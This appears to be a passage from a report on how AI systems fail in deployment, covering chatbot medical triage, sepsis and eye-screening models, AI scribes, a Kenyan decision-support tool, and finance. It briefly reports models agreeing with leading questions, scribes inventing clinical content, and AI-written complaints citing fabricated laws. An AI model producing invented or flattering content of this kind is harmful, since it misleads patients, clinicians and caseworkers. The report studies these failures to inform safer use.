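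| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between the first row and the third, but the emergency rate tripled. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored C. Many of these answers advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. For example, the models typically advised the diabetic patient without laboratory results to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The scorers were told to ignore such conditions,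 so they usually scored this advice C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D every time.

In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued roughly that people should let chatbots talk naturally, but they withdrew this general claim after the effect reversed with the original cases. Their first experiment, with 17 cases of their own, had supported it. For an asthma case, three of five models rarely chose the letter for emergency care but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. They caution that each format produced a new answer, so their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers read it.

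Doctors may also disagree about the right answer. The three doctors who set the original answers considered the asthma case a clear emergency, but the doctor who checked a sample of the results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice. That doctor rated 20 of the 23 sampled responses as safe, although the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

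Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, which is free to the public, repeatedly gave a less urgent recommendation than their doctors considered safe for one kind of asthma attack, and sometimes for diabetic ketoacidosis. Their results don't establish that it misses half of all emergencies, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that this headline rate is unstable. But the second study can't show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because it tested models through developers' programming interfaces. The researchers had no access to the product, which wasn't available in their region.

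This limitation matters especially for another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing people to a suicide and crisis line. The researchers tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants, and in ten of the cases the banner never appeared in any variant. For one patient, it appeared every time the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results. Tests of the underlying models would miss this failure because the banner is part of the product.

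Neither side tested real patients. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", and the company told OPB that the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. When referees made a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that results would probably be worse in real use, because their cases were complete and well organised, whereas Bean and colleagues had found that people leave out information.

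Their own data make this less certain. When they removed the laboratory results and other findings, under-triage of emergencies fell slightly, from 56.2% to 46.9%, which could be due to chance, while over-triage of the mildest cases rose from 34.4% to 95.3%. With less information, the chatbot generally became more cautious. Real patients can also answer questions, but the prompt didn't allow this. But patients may repeat other people's reassurances, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such remarks affected borderline cases. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one.

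### Before the complaint becomes a case

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had a clear description of their symptoms written by doctors, whereas a real patient has only the symptoms. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most medical tests of LLMs begin after someone has done the difficult work of turning a vague complaint into a case. They call the distance between complaint and case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and history alone.

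They wrote four conversations that each open with a short message that usually sounds harmless. In one, the patient first reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning. Over the next three messages, the patient mentions having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection, breathing strangely and planning to go to sleep. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, the same emergency as in the ChatGPT Health test, but here the relevant facts are spread across several messages.

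Hua and colleagues ran the four scripts on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. They were more careful when the patient opened with chest pain, which sounds alarming. Once the scripted patient revealed the dangerous facts, the models identified the risk and usually corrected the patient's plan, so they had the medical knowledge but hadn't asked for the information they needed to use it.

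The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most urgent questions first, challenge unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and summarise the case for a clinician. Premature advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none. But the patient's messages were scripted, so the key facts came out at set points whatever the model asked. In another test, a language model played the patient and gave information only when asked. The patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it, so asking questions first didn't ensure that the models asked the right ones.

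Hua and colleagues ran each of four cases once as a demonstration, and they say the results don't show that chatbots usually miss emergencies. The experiment included no comparison with human doctors or nurses. Its more realistic part relied on a simulated patient, a method that predicted human results poorly in Bean and colleagues' study.

Records of real conversations avoid that problem. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed health questions in two large collections of chatbot conversations, with help from clinicians. It found people giving incomplete context, expressing emotion and asking leading questions, which can encourage a model to agree. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tests models on 171 questions that arose naturally from patients. It keeps each question and the preceding dialogue fixed while giving the models progressively more procedural and clinical information.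 It judges the answers against what an expert would have said with the information available to the assistant, so models don't have to guess facts that nobody provided. Because the conversations are recorded, however, the patients can't answer new questions from a model.

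## What goes wrong when clinical AI enters hospitals and clinics?

Hospitals and clinics have trained staff who can catch a model's mistakes, which people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home usually lack. But busy wards, slow connections and established habits can make a good model useless. Researchers have examined this closely for two narrow systems that predate the current generation of AI, a sepsis score in US hospitals and an eye-screening tool in Thailand. More recent studies cover software that drafts doctors' notes and a tool that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya, both built on general language models.

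### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis from their medical records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

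Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't done the tuning the model needs before use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals.

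Part of the explanation may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model seems to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) also point to Epic's use of non-clinical labels to decide which patients had sepsis, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

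Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The old version kept running silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The hospitals had changed the model but not their alert procedures, so the old model was a large part of the problem. But no site ran the new version untuned, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Epic's redesign and how much from the local tuning.

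The new version's results still varied a lot between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon, whose patients tend to be more complex. A hospital can't safely use another's alert threshold. Michigan, for example, would catch far fewer cases with Emory's. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share of alerts that were correct, partly because sepsis was rarer there, as in the earlier screening example.

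The last row of the table depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no complete blood count is available. At Michigan, almost a third of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score.

Staff at the four systems would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers then count as signs of infection. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the new version saves lives. Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version in August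 2025, and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, whose replies took up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that could grade a picture within minutes. In earlier tests, its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90%.

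Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics that were introducing the system. In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken, and in a bright room patients' pupils stay small, so the photographs come out dark. Google had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong grades, but nurses sometimes found that the system rejected images they could read themselves.

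The system also needed an internet connection to upload each picture. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. The original procedure sent patients whose pictures were rejected to a specialist, sometimes at a hospital an hour away, even if their eyes were healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared causing unnecessary trips. The researchers then changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected pictures before anyone had to travel.

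An accuracy test that leaves out ungradable pictures would miss these problems. The system did well on the pictures it graded. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics over much of the same period. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, with almost the same specificity. A more tolerant model would have accepted more of the dark pictures, but clinics could also have taken better pictures by darkening the room, which did not require Google to change the model.

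### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. Mistakes can arise when the scribe transcribes the conversation, when it summarises the transcript, when the note moves into other systems, or when the doctor checks it.

An AI scribe's summary errors can be more dangerous than its transcription errors because they sound medically plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe, used by cardiologists working in Dutch, that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would spot either mistake at once. But the same clinic's scribe also once added advice to continue chemotherapy when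 a patient had only described a history of cancer.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, measured how often an AI scribe's draft notes contain mistakes. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18.0% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included details from the conversation in 9.3%. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Another included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan.

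The doctors gave 68% of the drafts a perfect score, but judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the pilot would have produced about 400 such drafts. This is a rough estimate because the doctors volunteered, chose which notes to rate and judged severity themselves.

These figures describe drafts, so they mostly measure the scribe's own errors. Much less is known about how many errors remain after the doctor's review. In the vendor's editing data for 960 notes, doctors had left 14.9% unchanged. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most drafts needed no correction. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, a difference that seems too large to come from the quality of the drafts alone. Researchers would need to compare the signed notes with the recordings to learn how many errors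 doctors miss.

Buyers can also fail to act on errors they find. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 scribes for healthcare providers to buy. Each vendor received the same two simulated consultations and submitted the notes its product wrote. Medical evaluators found that 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 9 invented content, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the notes. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still pass.

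Two recordings can't establish how often a scribe makes mistakes in practice. The test may also have understated the errors, because vendors ran it on their own premises and could have tried several times before choosing a note. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports other objections from doctors. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said the tests dated from 2024 and that models had since become much more accurate. Li and others also pointed out that the tests left out the doctor's review. That objection is fair, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the approved scribes didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note, so the province had no routine way of monitoring the safeguard it relied on.

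A scribe can also cause harm when its notes are accurate. In September 2024, an Ontario hospital had a privacy breach involving an unapproved transcription tool that a former employee had used. The tool recorded a meeting in which staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A better language model would not have prevented the breach, because the notes would still have gone to the same people. To protect privacy, some Canadian practices keep scribes separate from the record system and have doctors copy the notes across by hand, but doctors can then paste a note into the wrong patient's file.

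Doctors have also adapted how they speak. Some spell out drug names, use both the brand and generic names, or repeat important details back to the patient, which also lets the patient correct any mistakes.

The benefits of scribes are substantial. Glauser cites a study of five US academic medical centres that linked scribes to 16 minutes less documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Among 263 physicians in another US study, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The Dutch-speaking cardiologists spent about 30% less time on documentation and made more eye contact with patients. Patients may not notice much difference, as satisfaction scores didn't change in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. Clinicians in that study considered the scribe safe as long as they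 examined every note.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends what the clinician has typed, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means there are no concerns, yellow means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red means the clinician must read a warning before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

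*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to make Penda's AI tool useful. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. At first it checked decisions when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.

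Other problems appeared only when clinicians tested the tool or used it in their clinics. Red warnings about incomplete medical histories came up so often that Penda had to relax the standard. Acknowledging one warning could trigger another about a note the clinician was still writing. When many clinicians used the tool at once, replies became too slow to be useful, which Penda discovered only by watching staff at work. Engineers cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when even an instant reply would have come too late, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

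From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half it ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. During the first month, clinicians had initial training but no further encouragement. Penda considered the warnings mostly good, but they made almost no difference that month. About 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it.

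In March Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic demonstrated the tool, managers coached clinicians who ignored it, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, used the visit records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, relative to those without it.

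| Type of error | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing the same model giving different results under different implementations. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, but afterwards they were not. The comparison between the two periods is less certain, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the result for choosing tests went slightly the other way. Penda had also improved the system's speed and revised the model's instructions during the first month, so the difference can't be attributed to coaching alone.

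A model can give correct advice and still fail to help. Early in the first month, an infant who later died came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them, because the warnings didn't yet appear reliably on screen. In three other safety reports, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a medicine unsuitable in early pregnancy. Penda found no case in which its advice actively caused harm.

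The study also had weaknesses. OpenAI funded it, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors agreed only modestly with each other and judged written records, which the tool encourages clinicians to fill in more fully. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and patients whose clinicians used it were no more likely to report feeling better eight days later.

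Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the effect on patients more directly in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned trip to hospital or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians changed the estimate to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but this difference could have been due to chance.

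The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, and some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. The quality of notes and treatment plans improved again, this time without making visits noticeably longer. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

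Clinicians' use of the advice was again a weak point. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. More coaching might have produced a larger benefit, but nobody has tested its effect on patients' health.

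A single warning may matter a great deal for some patients. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

### Do clinicians lose skill or rely on AI too much?

Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. Among clinicians who could see its warnings, the share of visits in which its first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. The share hardly changed among clinicians who couldn't see them. In other settings, researchers worry that clinicians will stop practising skills when a machine does the work for them.

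The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had started using AI for some colonoscopies. It compares examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

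This was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients examined with AI weren't chosen at random, so the later examinations without AI may have involved patients with fewer growths to find. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so critics suggested that tired or hurried doctors might explain the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a warning that needs testing rather than an established effect.

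Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The increase from before to after almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

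AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, and neither group clearly gained or lost skill. The study followed the same doctors throughout, which is an advantage over the Polish study, but it included only 13 doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Training with AI might even help beginners, as Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, from a retrospective comparison of just six doctors.

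Even doctors who haven't lost any skill can rely too much on AI. Sánchez describes experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. Doctors can also make too little use of AI. In a randomised trial of written diagnostic cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Like the members of the public who consulted chatbots about their symptoms, the physicians with access got much less from the model than it could provide.

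These risks come alongside large benefits in some kinds of screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut scan-reading work by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload didn't appear to cause more missed cancers. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Even if the Polish result were entirely due to lost skill, a hospital could still find more adenomas overall by using AI, as long as its doctors didn't have to work without it too often.

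## Which failures has finance seen, and which can arise only across many firms?

Financial firms automated trading, lending and fraud checks long before they had language models, and one of their best-known integration failures involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, tried to fill 212 small orders from retail customers. Its order router, the program that sends orders to the market, kept sending orders for 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

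The New York Stock Exchange had just introduced a programme for retail orders. Orders eligible for the programme triggered a known defect in Knight's router, which then stopped recognising when it had filled an order, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Before trading began, another Knight system had sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The SEC found that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and didn't act on them that day.

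Knight could have tested the router on months of earlier orders and still missed the defect if none of them triggered it. A limit outside the router, such as one that stopped all trading once purchases reached ten times what customers had ordered, would have contained the damage whatever the cause. The same kind of limit can contain an AI agent's mistakes, because it works even when the agent is wrong.

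### AI failures inside one firm

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But staff said call volumes were rising and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and confirmed it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs, as Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error* reported.

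The bank's admission is strong evidence that the staffing decision was wrong, but weak evidence that the bot worked badly. The union complained that the bank was not open about call volumes, so outsiders can't check either account. Both could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while demand rose by 3,000, staff would have had 1,000 more calls to answer. A test of the bot could show how often it understood callers. To decide whether it could do without 45 people, the bank also needed to know how many callers rang back or asked for a person, and how many calls to expect in the following months.

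Few other AI failures inside financial firms have been publicly documented in this much detail. In its response to the Mills Review, a UK inquiry into AI in consumer finance, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said it received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although around three-quarters of UK financial firms now use it. The Ombudsman settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, so such complaints would naturally go to it. The low number could mean that the systems work well, but complaint records can miss failures for the same reason the incident databases do. Someone whose card stops working abroad, for example, may never learn that a fraud model blocked it. The Ombudsman also warned that automated sorting of customers' enquiries could overlook people with complex or unusual vulnerabilities, but it reported no case of this.

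Changes in the economy could cause failures that are just as hard to see. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how higher interest rates and costs are leaving some households with less money to spare. A credit model trained in easier years may still rank applicants correctly by risk but underestimate how many will default.

Suppose a lender earns £40 on a £1,000 loan if the customer repays it and loses £600 if the customer defaults. For applicants with a 2% default rate, the average loan earns 0.98 × £40 − 0.02 × £600, or about £27. If their default rate rises to 7%, the average loan loses about £5. A model that still predicts 2% will keep approving these loans, and the lender may not notice for months because defaults take time to appear. Retraining on recent loans would help. The lender could instead keep the model and pause approvals whenever early missed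 payments exceed the forecast.

Fraud models may face a similar distribution shift when customers let AI agents shop and pay for them. Twenty purchases in a minute would look suspicious from a person but could be normal for an agent. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says banks will need to establish which system started a payment, for whom and with what authority. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside automated access to customers' accounts. This reduces the risk of unauthorised payments but can also block agents that customers want to use.

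### Customers who bring their own chatbots

Many people now ask general chatbots about money without going through a bank. The Mills Review found that 29% of consumers who had shopped for pensions and investments in the previous 12 months had used AI, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*. The charity Citizens Advice, which provides regulated debt advice, sees people increasingly using and trusting language models for financial advice. In its response to the *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, it says that accurate advice could benefit consumers but that the advice it has seen lacks nuance.

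Observations like these can't show how often chatbots give wrong financial guidance. Measuring that would require comparing the model alone with people using it, as Bean and colleagues did for medical advice. Customers, like patients, may leave out the fact that matters most. Someone might ask whether to move an old pension into a cheaper fund without mentioning that the pension guarantees an income for life. Even if the chatbot compared the charges correctly, the customer could give up a guarantee worth much more than the savings.

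Many of these mistakes won't appear in complaint records either, because complaints about bad financial advice from unregulated AI platforms fall outside the Ombudsman's remit.

After the Ombudsman's staff give an initial assessment of a complaint, the parties can respond. From an early analysis of a small sample, the Ombudsman estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of these responses. It published the estimate on 2 April 2026 without saying how many cases it had examined or how it had recognised the use of AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The figure is therefore a rough indication, and it measures the use of AI, not its mistakes. Some of the responses were coherent and well organised, and the Ombudsman notes that AI can help people who struggle with writing or face a language barrier.

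Other submissions were long and incoherent or contained errors. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* gives examples of these errors, including fabricated laws, misquoted regulations and invented past decisions. Some professional representatives, who can charge up to 30% of any compensation, have answered a six-to-eight-page provisional decision with about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. Heavy use of AI has also made some people less willing to compromise, so more cases go to an ombudsman for a final decision.

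As with invented court citations, the model and the user both contribute to these failures. The failures also affect people who never used a chatbot, because caseworkers checking invented rules have less time for other cases. Financial firms told the Ombudsman that they receive similar complaints, which slow their replies but haven't yet caused serious operational problems.

### When ten firms share a fault

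Markets can spread the cost of a mistake much further and faster than a complaints queue. Suppose ten investment firms each use an AI system that has a 1% chance, on any trading day, of wrongly deciding to sell. If the firms' faults are independent, the chance that five or more sell wrongly on the same day is:

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 10) C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*) ≈ 0.000000024

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* firms out of ten. Nearly all of the total comes from the first term, 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5. The total is about 2 in 100 million. With 250 trading days a year, that would happen about once in 165,000 years.

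If all ten firms use one model, and a single fault in it makes them all sell, the chance that they all sell wrongly on a given day is 1%, or two or three days a year. Each firm still sells wrongly on one day in 100, as before, so its test results would look the same in both cases. The table also includes arrangements between these extremes. In the last row, each firm's total error rate is still 1%, but a tenth of its errors come from a fault that affects all ten firms.

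| How the firms' faults are connected | Chance that five or more sell wrongly on one day | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | About 2 in 100 million | 1 in 10^20 |
| Five models, each used by two firms | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two models, each used by five firms | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One model used by all ten | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Separate models, with a tenth of faults shared | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

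When even a tenth of the faults are shared, five or more firms are about 40,000 times as likely to sell wrongly at once as when none are. With models from two suppliers instead of one, five firms sell wrongly about twice as often, because a fault in either model is enough, but all ten do so only a hundredth as often. Whether two suppliers are safer than one therefore depends on how many simultaneous sales the market can absorb.

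These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and they assume that every firm using a faulty model makes the same mistake. In practice, firms can give the same base model different instructions, data and trading limits, which would make their errors less alike. Firms with different models can also fail together if they all buy the same faulty price data.

In 2024, a fault in ordinary software, an update from the security company CrowdStrike, disrupted operations at many organisations. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites this example in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers. She argues that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before.

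### Selling together when every model works

Firms can also cause a systemic failure without making any mistakes. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each sells once the price has fallen by a set limit. Each fund's sale lowers the price by another percentage point. If the funds' limits are 2%, 3%, 4% and so on up to 11%, a 2% fall on bad news makes the first fund sell. That takes the fall to 3%, so the second fund sells, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 12%. If the limits are instead 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, the same 2% fall makes only the first fund sell, and the price ends down 3%.

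Every fund followed a reasonable rule for limiting losses, and all ten could have passed tests run on each fund alone. The fall was larger because their limits were close together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, made a similar point in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, it judged that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system works as intended.

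AI could make firms' decisions more alike, because many may rely on similar models and data, or less alike. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, which covers an earlier Bank paper, mentions that AI might reduce herding, the tendency of investors to buy or sell together, through better risk management and more personalised investment strategies. Which effect is stronger will depend on how firms set up their systems, so testing a base model can't settle the question.

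People can herd without AI. The Bank of England says hedge funds that pursue similar strategies with a lot of borrowed money are common in many government bond markets. Its market contacts suggest some of these funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026 by reducing their borrowing, which usually means selling bonds. Spillovers to other markets were limited. The Bank doesn't attribute the episode to AI, but the episode shows that similar strategies can add to a market movement.

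Customers' own assistants could have the same effect on a bank. If a rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble, moving one customer's savings elsewhere is a cautious choice. But if assistants move the savings of 200,000 customers within an hour, the bank may run short of cash even if the rumour is false. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this risk by a group of experts that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One member suggested that agents actively driving customers' behaviour would need stronger controls, including a way to halt them.

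### The Bank of England's simulations

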